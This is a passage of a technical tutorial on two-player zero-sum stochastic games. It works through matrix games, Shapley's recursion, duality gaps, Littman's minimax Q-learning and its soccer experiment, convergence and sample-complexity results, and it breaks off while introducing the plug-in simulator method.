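# Minimax Q-learning and optimistic reinforcement learning in two-player zero-sum stochastic games

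## The game, its value, and what counts as solving it

A two-player zero-sum stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is a game of several steps in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The pair of actions determines how much one player wins from the other and the probability of each possible next state, so to play well, a player has to weigh the immediate payoff against the position that follows. A typical example is simplified football on a small grid, where the state records where the two players stand and who has the ball, and each player must move without knowing what the other will do.

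Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's players know the rules. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought the model into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns the effects of its actions by trying them. Learning a game this way raises statistical questions that Shapley did not have to face, chiefly how many plays it takes. These questions require an exact definition of playing well, which starts from games that last a single step.

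### Matrix games

In a matrix game, each player moves once. The max-player picks row a from A rows, the min-player picks column b from B columns, and the max-player receives M(a, b) from the min-player. For example, a 2 × 2 game could have entries 1/2 and 1/4 in row a1, and 1/4 and 1 in row a2.

Li and Man (2025), in *Minimax via No Regret I*, approach such games by asking who goes first. If the max-player has to announce a row, the min-player answers a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, and the payoff is 1/4 either way. If the min-player has to announce a column, the max-player can get 1/2 against b1 and 1 against b2, so the min-player announces b1 and the payoff is 1/2. Each player therefore does better by 1/4 when they see the other's move before choosing.

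Randomness removes that advantage. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and announcing the probabilities does not reveal which action will be drawn. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any matrix game with mixed strategies, it does not matter who announces first. The highest expected payoff the max-player can guarantee by going first equals the lowest expected payoff the min-player can hold them to by going first, and this payoff is the minimax value of the game.

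A linear program, meaning an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, finds it. In the form that Shah gives in lecture slides, the unknowns are the max-player's probabilities μ(a) and a guaranteed amount v:

maximise v, subject to Σₐ μ(a)·M(a, b) ≥ v for every column b, with Σₐ μ(a) = 1 and every μ(a) ≥ 0.

Each constraint covers one column, which is a single reply by the min-player. Checking the columns suffices because no mixed reply can do better than the best single column. The program can be solved in time polynomial in A and B, and its dual gives the min-player's mixed strategy.

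For the matrix above, let μ be the probability of a1. The two constraints are μ/2 + (1 − μ)/4 ≥ v for b1 and μ/4 + (1 − μ) ≥ v for b2. The left side of the first increases with μ and the left side of the second decreases, so v is largest where they are equal, at μ = 3/4, which gives v = 7/16. The min-player then does equally well with either column. Kandasamy, in *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, solves small games directly from this indifference, without a linear program. The matrix is symmetric, so the min-player's optimal mix also puts 3/4 on the first action.

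Littman uses rock-paper-scissors to show why a learner in such games must be able to randomise. The linear program gives a value of 0 and a probability of 1/3 for each throw. A player who always makes the same throw loses every time to an opponent who has noticed.

### Several steps

In an episodic stochastic game, two players play a matrix game at each of H steps. The game in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) has S states, and every episode begins in the same one, s₁. At step h the players see the state s and simultaneously choose actions a and b. The max-player receives a reward rₕ(s, a, b) between 0 and 1, and the min-player loses the same amount. Each player then sees the other's action, and the next state is s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a, b). The total reward in an episode therefore lies between 0 and H. Both the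 rewards and the transition probabilities may change from step to step.

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and in its most general form it can depend on the entire history of play. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes two simpler kinds. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. A stationary policy is usually inadequate in a game of fixed length, because good play depends on how much time is left. Here μ denotes a policy of the max-player, ν a policy of the min-player, and V(μ, ν) the expected total reward when the players use μ and ν from the start of the game.

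The discounted form has no last step. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1, and Littman notes that one can read γ as the probability that the game continues after each move. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry explains that Shapley's original games also have some chance of ending at every step, whatever the players do, so play stops after finitely many steps with probability 1 and the expected payoff is finite.

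A turn-based game is the special case in which only one player has a choice in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* defines a Markov decision process as a turn-based game in which the maximiser owns every state where anyone has a choice, so single-player problems are included. The matrix at each state of a turn-based game has only one row or one column, so its value is an ordinary minimum or maximum. As Littman points out, some deterministic policy then does as well as the best random one, whereas in simultaneous-move games a player may have to randomise to play optimally.

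The running example is a two-step game small enough to solve by hand. It has a start state and two other states, x and y. The players' actions in the start state at step 1 determine whether they spend step 2 in x or y.

| Step and state | Max-player's action | Min-player plays b1 | Min-player plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, start | a1 | pays 0, leads to x | pays 0, leads to y |
| 1, start | a2 | pays 0, leads to y | pays 1/2, leads to x |
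| 2, x | a1 | pays 1 | pays 0 |
| 2, x | a2 | pays 0 | pays 1 |
| 2, y | a1 | pays 1 | pays 0 |
| 2, y | a2 | pays 0 | pays 1/3 |

The transitions happen to be deterministic, which keeps the arithmetic short. A learner would not know that in advance.

### Shapley's recursion

Shapley's insight was that a stochastic game breaks up into matrix games if one works backwards. Suppose the value Vₕ₊₁(s′) of every state at the next step is already in hand. Then the players in state s at step h face a matrix game whose entries are the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

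Qₕ(s, a, b) = rₕ(s, a, b) + Σ over s′ of Pₕ(s′ | s, a, b)·Vₕ₊₁(s′)

Vₕ(s) = the minimax value of the matrix Qₕ(s, ·, ·)

The recursion starts from V = 0 after the last step and runs back to step 1.

In the example, state x at step 2 is a matching game with payoffs of 1 on the diagonal, so both players mix evenly and the value is 1/2. In state y the second diagonal entry is only 1/3. The max-player makes the min-player indifferent by choosing a1 with a probability μ that satisfies μ = (1 − μ)/3, which gives μ = 1/4 and a value of 1/4. The max-player chooses the less rewarding action, a2, more often because if μ were higher, the min-player could hold the expected payoff below 1/4 by always choosing b2.

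Each entry of the step 1 matrix is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, x or y. The pair (a1, b1) has reward 0 and leads to x, so its entry is 1/2. The pairs (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) have reward 0 and lead to y, so their entries are 1/4. The pair (a2, b2) has reward 1/2 and leads to x, so its entry is 1. The resulting matrix game has value 7/16, and each player's optimal strategy plays their first action with probability 3/4. A max-player who uses a pure action at step 1 can guarantee only 1/4, however well they play afterwards.

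Renault's (2019) *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* gives a short proof that the recursion is correct. The max-player can guarantee at least the value of the current matrix by playing an optimal mix in it and then an optimal strategy in the shorter game that remains. The min-player can likewise hold the max-player to at most that value. The matrix value is therefore the value of the game, and the strategies that achieve it are Markov. Von Neumann's theorem alone does not give this result for Markov policies because, as Liu and colleagues remark, V(μ, ν) is not in general linear in each player's policy separately. For example, the max-player's chance of playing a1 at step 1 and again at x is a product of two of their own probabilities.

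The discounted game has no last step to work backward from, so Shapley started with any guess at the state values and applied the same operation repeatedly, with γ multiplying the next value. This works for two reasons, which Kalogiannis (2021) explains in detail in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. First, if every entry of a matrix changes by at most d, its value changes by at most d, since either player can keep the old mix and lose at most d. Second, if two guesses at the state values differ by at most d, the matrices built from them differ by at most γd, because averaging over next states cannot enlarge a difference and the discount shrinks it. Each round therefore reduces the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated rounds converge to a single fixed point from any start, and the optimal mixes at that fixed point form stationary optimal policies.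 At γ = 0.9, about 66 rounds cut the initial error a thousandfold.

This gets slower as γ approaches 1. Farina's 2024 notes describe computing equilibria as tractable when γ is bounded away from 1 and an approximate answer is enough, but as an open problem in general, even for two-player zero-sum games.

Renault's first example shows that an optimal policy may not exist without discounting. The game has one live state. If both players choose their first action, the payoff is 0 and they play again. If exactly one of them does, the max-player receives 1 at every later step. If neither does, the max-player receives 0 forever. Renault weights the present step by λ = 1 − γ, which keeps values on the scale of a single reward, and finds a value of 1/(1 + √λ). The max-player's optimal probability of choosing the risky second action is √λ/(1 + √λ), which is 1/11 at γ = 0.99 and goes to 0 as γ approaches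 1. With no discount, the max-player can guarantee any amount below 1 but has no policy that guarantees 1. Always choosing the first action earns 0 if the min-player does the same, and if the max-player has a positive chance of taking the risky action at some step, the min-player can choose its own second action at that step and hold the payoff to 0 with that probability. Littman was referring to this problem when he wrote that in many undiscounted games it is best to postpone risky actions indefinitely.

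The episodic game needs no contraction argument, because H backward passes compute its value exactly, but estimation errors still add up across steps. If a learner's estimate of each matrix entry has a new error of up to d at every step, its estimate of the start state's value can be off by as much as H·d. In the discounted game, the corresponding bound is d/(1 − γ).

### Best responses and the duality gap

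If the min-player's policy ν is fixed, the max-player faces a single-player problem, a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions are the game's own, averaged over ν's action probabilities. An optimal policy for this problem is a best response to ν. Computing one takes a single backward pass, with an ordinary maximum in place of the matrix game's value, and a deterministic best response always exists.

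A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. The duality gap measures how far a pair falls short of that:

gap(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)

The gap of a policy pair (μ, ν) is the most an opponent could win against ν minus what μ guarantees against the worst opponent. The value of the game, V⋆, lies between these two quantities, so the gap is never negative. It is the sum of the min-player's and max-player's shortfalls, each measured against V⋆, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues define an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium as a pair whose gap is at most ε. Later methods also compute a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a looser kind of solution, as an intermediate step.

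Suppose both players in the example choose actions uniformly at random in every state. The max-player's best response to this earns 1/2 in x and 1/2 in y, where a1 wins 1 with probability 1/2, and plays a2 at step 1, for a total of 3/4. The min-player's best response holds the max-player to 1/2 in x and 1/6 in y, and plays b1 at step 1, for a total of 1/3. The duality gap is 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12, which is large for a game whose value is 7/16. Most of the gap comes from the min-player's random policy, which contributes 5/16, while the max-player's contributes 5/48.

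Papers define the error of a policy pair differently, which is easy to miss when comparing results. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the two players' individual gains from switching, whereas the duality gap is the sum of those gains. Uniform play earns 13/24 on average, and either player could improve on that by 5/24, so the book's measure is 5/24 and the duality gap is 5/12. In general, the book's measure lies between half the duality gap and the whole of it. The choice of definition affects only constants, but a policy pair with error at most ε under the book's definition may have a duality gap as large as 2ε.

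### Why a correct value is not yet a safe policy

The value is a single number, and many bad policies are consistent with it. In the example the max-player's policies differ enormously in what they guarantee, yet every one of them earns the same against an equilibrium opponent:

| Max-player's policy | Earns against the min-player's equilibrium policy | Guarantees against any opponent |
|---|---|---|
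| Equilibrium mix at every state | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| Even odds at every state | 7/16 | 1/3 |
| a1 at step 1, equilibrium mix at step 2 | 7/16 | 1/4 |
| a1 at every state | 7/16 | 0 |

The middle column is constant because the min-player's equilibrium mix makes the max-player indifferent among all actions. A max-player who always plays a1 would therefore average exactly 7/16, the true value, when tested against that mix. A min-player who noticed the pattern would play b1 to reach x and then b2, leaving the max-player with a payoff of 0.

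Littman's grid football experiments show the same thing in practice. Two policies trained with ordinary Q-learning, a single-player method, won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and neither policy won a single game against its challenger. Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in that game has a perfect defence.

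A learner can get a safe policy by accurately estimating the whole matrix Qₕ(s, ·, ·) at every state and step, then playing the optimal mix for each estimated matrix. If every entry is within d of the truth, the optimal mix for an estimated matrix can guarantee up to 2d less than the optimal mix for the true one. These losses add up over the H steps, so the value the policy guarantees can fall short of V⋆ by as much as 2H·d. In a 50-step game, a learner relying on this argument alone would need every entry to be within ε/100 of the truth to be sure that its policy guarantees at least V⋆ − ε.

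### Regret and sample complexity

Sample complexity, a common measure of learning speed, is the number of samples or episodes that suffices to reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. Papers differ in whether they count samples or episodes. Theorists state sample complexity up to constant factors, writing Õ(·) for an upper bound that also hides logarithmic factors and Ω(·) for a lower bound, a number of samples below which no method can succeed on every game. Some upper bounds hold only once the amount of data exceeds a minimum called the burn-in.

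Nash regret measures an algorithm's performance by the policies it plays while learning. If the algorithm plays the pair (μᵏ, νᵏ) in episode k, its Nash regret after K episodes is the sum of the K duality gaps. In the example, playing uniformly would add 5/12 to the regret in every episode. If an algorithm learns, its regret grows more slowly than K, typically like √K, so the average gap falls towards zero.

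An algorithm with low regret also gives low sample complexity. If we run it for K episodes and output one of the K pairs it played, chosen uniformly at random, the expected gap of that pair is the regret divided by K. If the regret is at most √(C·K), where C collects the dependence on the size of the game, the expected gap is at most √(C/K), so K = C/ε² episodes bring it down to ε. Chen and colleagues give this argument for a single player, where C is of order H³SA, so H³SA/ε² episodes suffice up to logarithmic factors. The argument carries over to two players because it requires only that the gaps are never negative and that the expected gap of a random pick is the average gap.

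Because the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality turns a bound on its average into a bound for the particular pair drawn. The chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds ten times its average is at most one in ten, so a bound that holds with 90% confidence is ten times larger. Since the bound shrinks only like 1/√K, offsetting that increase takes a hundred times as many episodes. Sharper arguments avoid most of the increase. The conversion does not bound the gap of the last pair played, which may be worse than average.

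It also matters that the regret is a sum of duality gaps. Liu and colleagues point out that R-max (2002) has a guarantee for a weaker kind of regret, and that this guarantee does not imply a bound on the number of samples needed to find an equilibrium.

### Where the data come from

How quickly a learner can learn a game depends on how it can collect data. With a simulator, also called a generative model, the learner chooses any state, step and pair of actions and receives a random next state drawn from the true probabilities, so it doesn't need to explore. In the example, the learner could sample (a2, b2) in state y a thousand times without ever playing step 1.

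In self-play the learner controls both players but must play the game from its start, so it reaches state y only when the players' first actions differ. If both sides settle early on a1 and b1, the learner never sees y and cannot learn that it is worth half as much to the max-player as x. Even equilibrium play visits y in only 3/8 of episodes. Chen and colleagues name two complications that do not arise with the simulator. The learner does not know beforehand which states are reachable or how to reach them, and each sample depends on decisions based on earlier samples.

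When the learner does not control its opponent, it chooses only one action in each pair. If the min-player always chooses b1, the max-player can visit both x and y but never observes the rewards for b2. The learner cannot expect to find an equilibrium from such data. It can still hope to collect about as much reward as the value of the game, or more if the opponent plays badly, and that goal needs its own definition of regret.

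### Units

Some results are stated in episodes and others in samples, so the same result can look better or worse by a factor of H. Each episode has H steps and each step yields one sample, so K episodes give T = K·H samples. For example, Liu and colleagues prove that their self-play algorithm needs Õ(H³SAB/ε²) episodes, which is Õ(H⁴SAB/ε²) samples.

Chen and colleagues describe a method that draws on the order of H³/ε² next states from a simulator, up to a logarithmic factor, for each combination of state, action pair and step. Because the transition probabilities may differ at every step, there are S·A·B·H such combinations, which adds a fourth factor of H and brings the total to the order of H⁴SAB/ε² samples.

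In discounted games, 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. It is the largest possible total reward when each reward is at most 1 and, on Littman's reading of γ, the expected length of the game. Chen and colleagues call it the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Sample bounds for discounted games have one fewer factor of the horizon, because the transition probabilities are the same at every step and there is only one table to learn. For a single player with a simulator, H⁴SA/ε² samples in the episodic case correspond to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) in the discounted case.

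The accuracy ε is also measured in total reward, which can be as large as H. An ε of 0.1 is 5% of the full range in the two-step example but 0.1% in a game of 100 steps, so a fixed ε becomes stricter as games get longer. If ε is instead a fixed fraction c of the range, so that ε = c·H, then H³/ε² episodes becomes H/c², which grows linearly with H rather than cubically.

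## Minimax Q-learning, step by step

Shapley's recursion needs the transition probabilities, which a learner does not have. In 1994 Littman proposed minimax Q-learning, which replaces the average over possible next states with the single next state that occurred. The learner keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a, b) for every state and pair of actions, plays the game, and updates one entry after each move.

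### The algorithm

Littman states the algorithm for the discounted game, with the learner as max-player. Every Q(s, a, b) and every state value V(s) starts at 1, the policy starts uniform, and the learning rate α starts at 1. On each move the learner goes through five steps:

1. In state s, pick an action uniformly at random with a small fixed probability. Otherwise draw the action from the current policy for s.
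2. Observe the reward r, the opponent's action b and the next state s′.
3. Replace Q(s, a, b) with (1 − α)·Q(s, a, b) + α·(r + γV(s′)).
4. Solve the matrix game Q(s, ·, ·) by linear program. Its optimal mix becomes the policy for s, and its value becomes V(s).
5. Multiply α by a number slightly below 1.

The target in step 3 is r + γV(s′). Its average over the possible next states equals the matrix entry that Shapley's recursion would compute from the current state values, so the learner never needs to estimate the transition probabilities. Any error in V(s′) carries over into the target, so accurate values spread backwards through the game, from states where the payoff is immediate to the states that lead to them.

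Ordinary Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single player, differs in steps 3 and 4. Its table has one entry Q(s, a) for each state and own action, ignoring the opponent's action b, and its target uses the largest entry at s′ instead of the value of a matrix game. The learner in effect averages over the opponent's actions, as if the opponent were part of the environment. This is correct against an opponent whose strategy never changes, and it leads to a best response.

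The running example shows why Q-learning is not a reliable way to find a safe policy. Against a min-player who always chooses its actions with equal probability, a Q-learner learns the best response, which is a2 at step 1 and then a1 in y, and receives 3/4 on average. But a min-player who answers with b1 and then b2 reduces that policy's payoff to 0.

The values that minimax Q-learning tries to learn don't depend on the opponent, because V(s′) is the value of the estimated matrix at s′, not what the players went on to earn there. The opponent's play only affects which entries the learner gets to correct. The learner has to see the opponent's actions, store B times as many entries as ordinary Q-learning, and solve a linear program on every move. Littman called the linear programming "somewhat problematic" and suggested approximate or iterative solutions, since the matrix at a state changes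 little from one visit to the next.

### One update by hand

Take the start state of the running example, whose true matrix has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1). The example ends after two steps, so γ can be 1. Suppose the learner has three entries right and underestimates the last:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The value of this matrix is 0.396, and the optimal mix plays a1 with probability 0.583. The players then choose a2 and b2. The max-player receives 1/2 and the game moves to x. The learner's estimate of the value of x is already correct at 1/2, so the target is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for (a2, b2) moves halfway from 0.6 to 1 and becomes 0.8. Solving the matrix again gives a value of 0.422, and the probability of a1 rises to 0.688.

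A higher value for a2 against b2 makes the max-player choose a2 less often, for the same reason that the max-player favours the less rewarding action in state y. The min-player now loses more by playing b2 against a2, so a smaller probability of a2 is enough to deter it from playing b2.

The update also made the policy safer. Assuming equilibrium play afterwards, the mix at the start state now guarantees 0.422 in the true game, up from 0.396. Two more updates with the same observation and learning rate would raise the entry to 0.9 and then 0.95. If the estimate of V(x) had still been its initial value of 1, however, the target would have been 1.5, and the entry would have exceeded its true value.

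### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on simplified football. Two players occupy different squares of a 4 × 5 grid, and on each turn each chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player standing there, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go. Carrying the ball into the goal scores one point, after which the board resets and either player may get the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

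The grid allows 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 combinations of positions and possession. Each has 25 action pairs, so minimax Q-learning has 19,000 entries to estimate, compared with 3,800 for ordinary Q-learning.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, with a 0.2 probability of a random action and a learning rate that fell from 1 to 0.01. Two used minimax Q-learning, one against a random opponent and the other against another minimax learner. The other two used ordinary Q-learning, one against a random opponent and the other against another Q-learner.

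Littman then froze each policy and played it for 100,000 steps against each of three opponents. The first moved at random. The second followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and won 99.5% of its games against the random player. The third was a challenger that Littman trained by Q-learning to beat the frozen policy it faced. Every step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate the discount. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won, with the number of games in brackets.

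| Policy | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0.0% (5,500) |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0.0% (1,200) |

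The policies perform almost equally well against the random opponent. Results against the hand-built player are misleading too, because the policy that did best there later lost every game to its challenger. Littman found that this Q-learner had happened on a perfect defence against that player's particular rules. He thought the two Q-learners' results would have been reversed against a slightly different opponent.

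The Q-learners lost to their challengers because their policies were deterministic. A challenger that has learned where the attacker goes can stand in that square and take the ball. Littman shows a position where the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

The minimax policies were much harder to beat but were not at equilibrium. The rules treat the two players alike, so an equilibrium policy would break even against any challenger, but these won only 35.0% and 37.5% of the time. Littman concluded that a million steps against a random opponent had not been enough. Each entry received an average of about 53 updates, and these were spread very unevenly. The difference between the two minimax policies also suggests too little training, because they should agree in the limit, but before then a strong opponent steers training towards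 the positions that matter. The challengers had limited training too, so a better one might have pushed the win rates below 35%.

In the 2019 *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman called the original paper "somewhat naive", with small experiments and no theoretical guarantee. Some critics had asked why a learner should be frozen after training, since one that keeps adapting can correct an action it has begun to overuse. Littman granted that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thought it reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good fixed policy. He had also warned in the 1994 paper that an opponent can lead a constantly adapting learner into a poor policy and then exploit it.

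### Why the estimates converge

Littman could not prove convergence in 1994. He later proved it with Csaba Szepesvári, in work published in 1996 and in a more general form in 1999. Shreyas and Vijesh (2024), in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm…*, state the result as follows. The table converges to the true Q with probability 1 if the players try every combination of state and actions infinitely often and if, for each entry, the learning rates β₁, β₂, … used at its successive updates have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum.

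The argument first splits each target into its average and noise. The noise has mean zero whatever has happened before, because the game draws the next state from the true probabilities. The average is the result of applying Shapley's operation once to the current table. That operation multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

If no entry is wrong by more than D from some point on, then every target is wrong by at most γD on average. As an entry keeps receiving updates, its old value counts for less and less, and it becomes a weighted average of recent targets in which the noise cancels out. Its error eventually falls to little more than γD. Once that holds for every entry, the same reasoning applies with γD in place of D, and repeating it shrinks the error toward zero. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) credits Tsitsiklis (1994) with this kind of argument for tables whose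 entries are updated at different times.

The two conditions on the learning rate follow from this picture. The rates must have an infinite sum, since otherwise the entry may always keep part of its starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, since otherwise the noise may never die out. A rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both conditions and makes the entry the plain average of all its targets so far.

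Littman's own schedule does not meet the theorem's condition that the learning rates for each entry sum to infinity. His rate shrinks by a constant factor on every move, so with the soccer settings the rates over an endless run sum to only about 217,000, shared among 19,000 entries. In principle, an entry that the players rarely visit could get stuck at a wrong value. The theorem therefore covers minimax Q-learning with a learning rate that decays more slowly, but not the exact version that produced the soccer policies.

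The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be extremely slow. Consider a game with one state, one action for each player and a reward of 0, so that the true value is 0. Suppose the estimate starts at 1 and γ = 0.9. With a learning rate of 1/n, the nth update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.1/n. The estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.1) and takes about five billion updates to reach 0.1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 229. However, a constant rate fails the second condition, and in a game with random transitions the estimates would keep fluctuating indefinitely.

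Variants of the algorithm mostly keep the proof and change the target. *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2019) uses the target w·(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − w)·V(s), where w is a fixed weight, and proves convergence under the same two conditions. Setting w above 1 can reduce the shrinking factor from γ to 1 − w(1 − γ), but only if every state has some chance of being followed by itself, whatever actions the players take. This would not help in the running example, which never repeats a state.

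Two other extensions drop the zero-sum assumption. Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning estimates a table for each player and replaces the minimax value at s′ with the players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the matrices estimated for that state. Its convergence conditions are restrictive because a general matrix game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning has stronger convergence properties. The learner is told whether the other player is a friend, which it can assume will help, or a foe, against which it uses the minimax value. Both methods reduce to minimax Q-learning in a two-player zero-sum game.

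### How long convergence takes

For almost thirty years, no one bounded the error of the unmodified algorithm after a given number of updates. Lee (2023) did so in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, under assumptions that remove the need to explore. Each update uses an independent draw of the state and both actions from a fixed distribution d, which gives every combination a positive probability. The learning rate α is constant, and rewards and initial estimates lie between −1 and 1. Lee analyzes the turn-based case, in which the min-player sees the max-player's action before replying, and remarks that the simultaneous case needs only minor adjustments.

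Lee treats the table of errors as a system of the kind studied in control theory. Each update multiplies the errors by a matrix that depends on which actions currently look optimal, and adds an offset that makes the system hard to analyse directly. Lee therefore builds two simpler systems without the offset and feeds them the same noise. One always stays above the true errors and the other below, so if both approach zero, the errors must too.

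Write N for the number of table entries, S·A·B, and let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest probabilities in d. After k updates, the expected error is at most

27·d_max·N·√α / (d_min^(3/2)·(1 − γ)^(5/2)) + terms that shrink geometrically with k.

Lee states the bound for the square root of the summed squared errors, but the proof bounds the largest single error, so it is safer to apply the result to that. The first term does not vanish with more updates, because with a constant learning rate, noise keeps affecting the estimates. A smaller α reduces this term but slows the decay of the others, which shrink at best by a factor of 1 − α·d_min·(1 − γ) per update.

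Balancing the two gives a bound on the number of updates. For a target error of ε, α has to be proportional to ε², and the bound then grows like d_max²·N² / (d_min⁴·(1 − γ)⁶·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. If d is uniform, this is N⁴/((1 − γ)⁶ε²). For the running example's 12-entry table, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds 10¹⁶ updates. The algorithm almost certainly needs far fewer. A single player with a simulator needs only about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Lee's result is useful because it shows that the number of updates is polynomial once d_min is given.

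Later papers have mostly widened the setting. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning*, add a version with a smoothed maximum and minimum, again for independent samples and a constant learning rate. Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, call the finite-time behaviour of minimax Q-learning "largely underexplored". They replace the table with a weighted sum of features and prove that the error falls like 1/√T after T updates, so an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

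The error bound of Gautam and colleagues depends indirectly on the number of states and actions, although they write that it does not. They assume that every component has at least probability σ of being updated, whatever happened earlier, and the bound grows as σ shrinks. With a plain table, σ cannot exceed 1/N. The theorem also assumes that the average update is a contraction, which is true for a table but is a strong requirement for general features.

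Their experiments train neural networks on Littman's soccer game and on a game in which a guard intercepts an invader. For well-chosen values of the weight w, the training loss is lower than with minimax Q-learning. On the larger soccer board, the loss is 0.021 at w = 1.2 and 0.356 at w = 2, compared with 0.177 for minimax Q-learning. The loss measures how closely the network fits its own targets, so without a challenger test like Littman's, a lower loss is not evidence that the policy is harder to exploit.

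For a single player, Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, remove the fixed distribution. Their Q-learner follows a policy that changes as it learns, and they assume only that some policy exists under which every state can be reached from every other. The number of samples is still of order 1/ε². In zero-sum games, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour relax the assumptions similarly for a different algorithm, in which each player sees only their own rewards. Earlier polynomial-time results for that setting needed strong assumptions about how easily play reaches every state, while theirs needs only one policy that reaches every state easily.

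### What the algorithm lacks

The convergence theorem requires the learner to keep visiting every state and trying every pair of actions. The algorithm does nothing to ensure this beyond occasionally taking a random action, chosen without regard to how much the learner already knows. In a long game, random actions can take exponentially long to reach a state that matters.

A corridor has H states, one for each step of an episode. In every state before the last, a1 moves the max-player to the next state, and a2 leads to a dead end where the reward is 0 for the rest of the episode. The min-player's choices have no effect until the last state, where the players play the matching game from state x, which has value 1/2. The whole game also has value 1/2, because the max-player can reach the last state by always choosing a1.

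A learner that chooses between its actions at even odds reaches the last state with probability (1/2)^(H − 1). For H = 20 this happens once in 524,288 episodes on average, and for H = 50 once in about 560 trillion. Until then, the learner sees only payoffs of 0 and has no reason to prefer a1. Lee's bound also worsens exponentially with the length of the corridor, because each extra state roughly halves d_min, which multiplies the required number of updates by about sixteen.

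Exploration takes even longer if a2 gives a reward of 0.01 before the dead end. If all estimates start at 0, the learner soon settles on a2, and with Littman's exploration probability of 0.2 it picks a1 only one time in ten. Reaching the end of a ten-state corridor then takes a billion episodes on average.

Littman's choice to start every estimate at 1 happens to help here, because an untried a1 looks better than a 0.01 payoff and the learner keeps following it down the corridor. But suppose a1 fails one time in ten and leads to the dead end. The learning rate is close to 1 early in training, so a single failure then pulls the estimate for a1 down to almost 0, and the learner goes back to a2. The algorithm doesn't record that it has tried a1 only once.

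An opponent can limit what the learner sees, just as bad luck can. In the retrospective, Littman concedes that the opponent's behaviour during training strongly affects what the learner can find out, and that an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to cooperate. A minimax learner might see only a small part of the game and then play "extremely poorly" once its policy is frozen.

Littman regarded R-max as a major improvement on this point. It builds an approximate model of the game and assigns the largest possible reward to any state it has not visited often enough, which encourages the learner to explore those states. It is guaranteed to play near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. Q-learning can have a comparable guarantee if the learner adds a bonus that depends on how often it has tried each Q-table entry. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free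 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one such algorithm, which finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in Õ(H⁴SAB/ε²) samples, although its burn-in is SABH¹⁰ samples. A learner with a simulator avoids the exploration problem because it can sample any state and pair of actions directly.

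## Learning from a simulator, and the limits no method can beat

A learner with a simulator doesn't need to explore, so it only has to decide how many samples to draw and from which states and action pairs. The most direct approach is to estimate the whole game from these samples and solve the estimated game.

### The plug-in method

The plug-in method has three steps:

1. For every state, step and pair of actions, draw N next states from the simulator.
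2. Estimate each transition probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a, b) by the fraction of the N draws that landed in s′.
3. Solve the game with these estimated probabilities by Shapley's recursion, and play its equilibrium policies in the real game.

Theorists usually assume that the learner knows the rewards, because estimating them takes far fewer samples than estimating the transitions.

In the running example, one draw per entry would reveal the whole game, because its transitions are deterministic. To see the effect of estimation errors, suppose instead that each action pair at step 1 leads to the state listed in the original table with probability 0.8 and to the other state with probability 0.2. Ten draws per pair might then come out like this:

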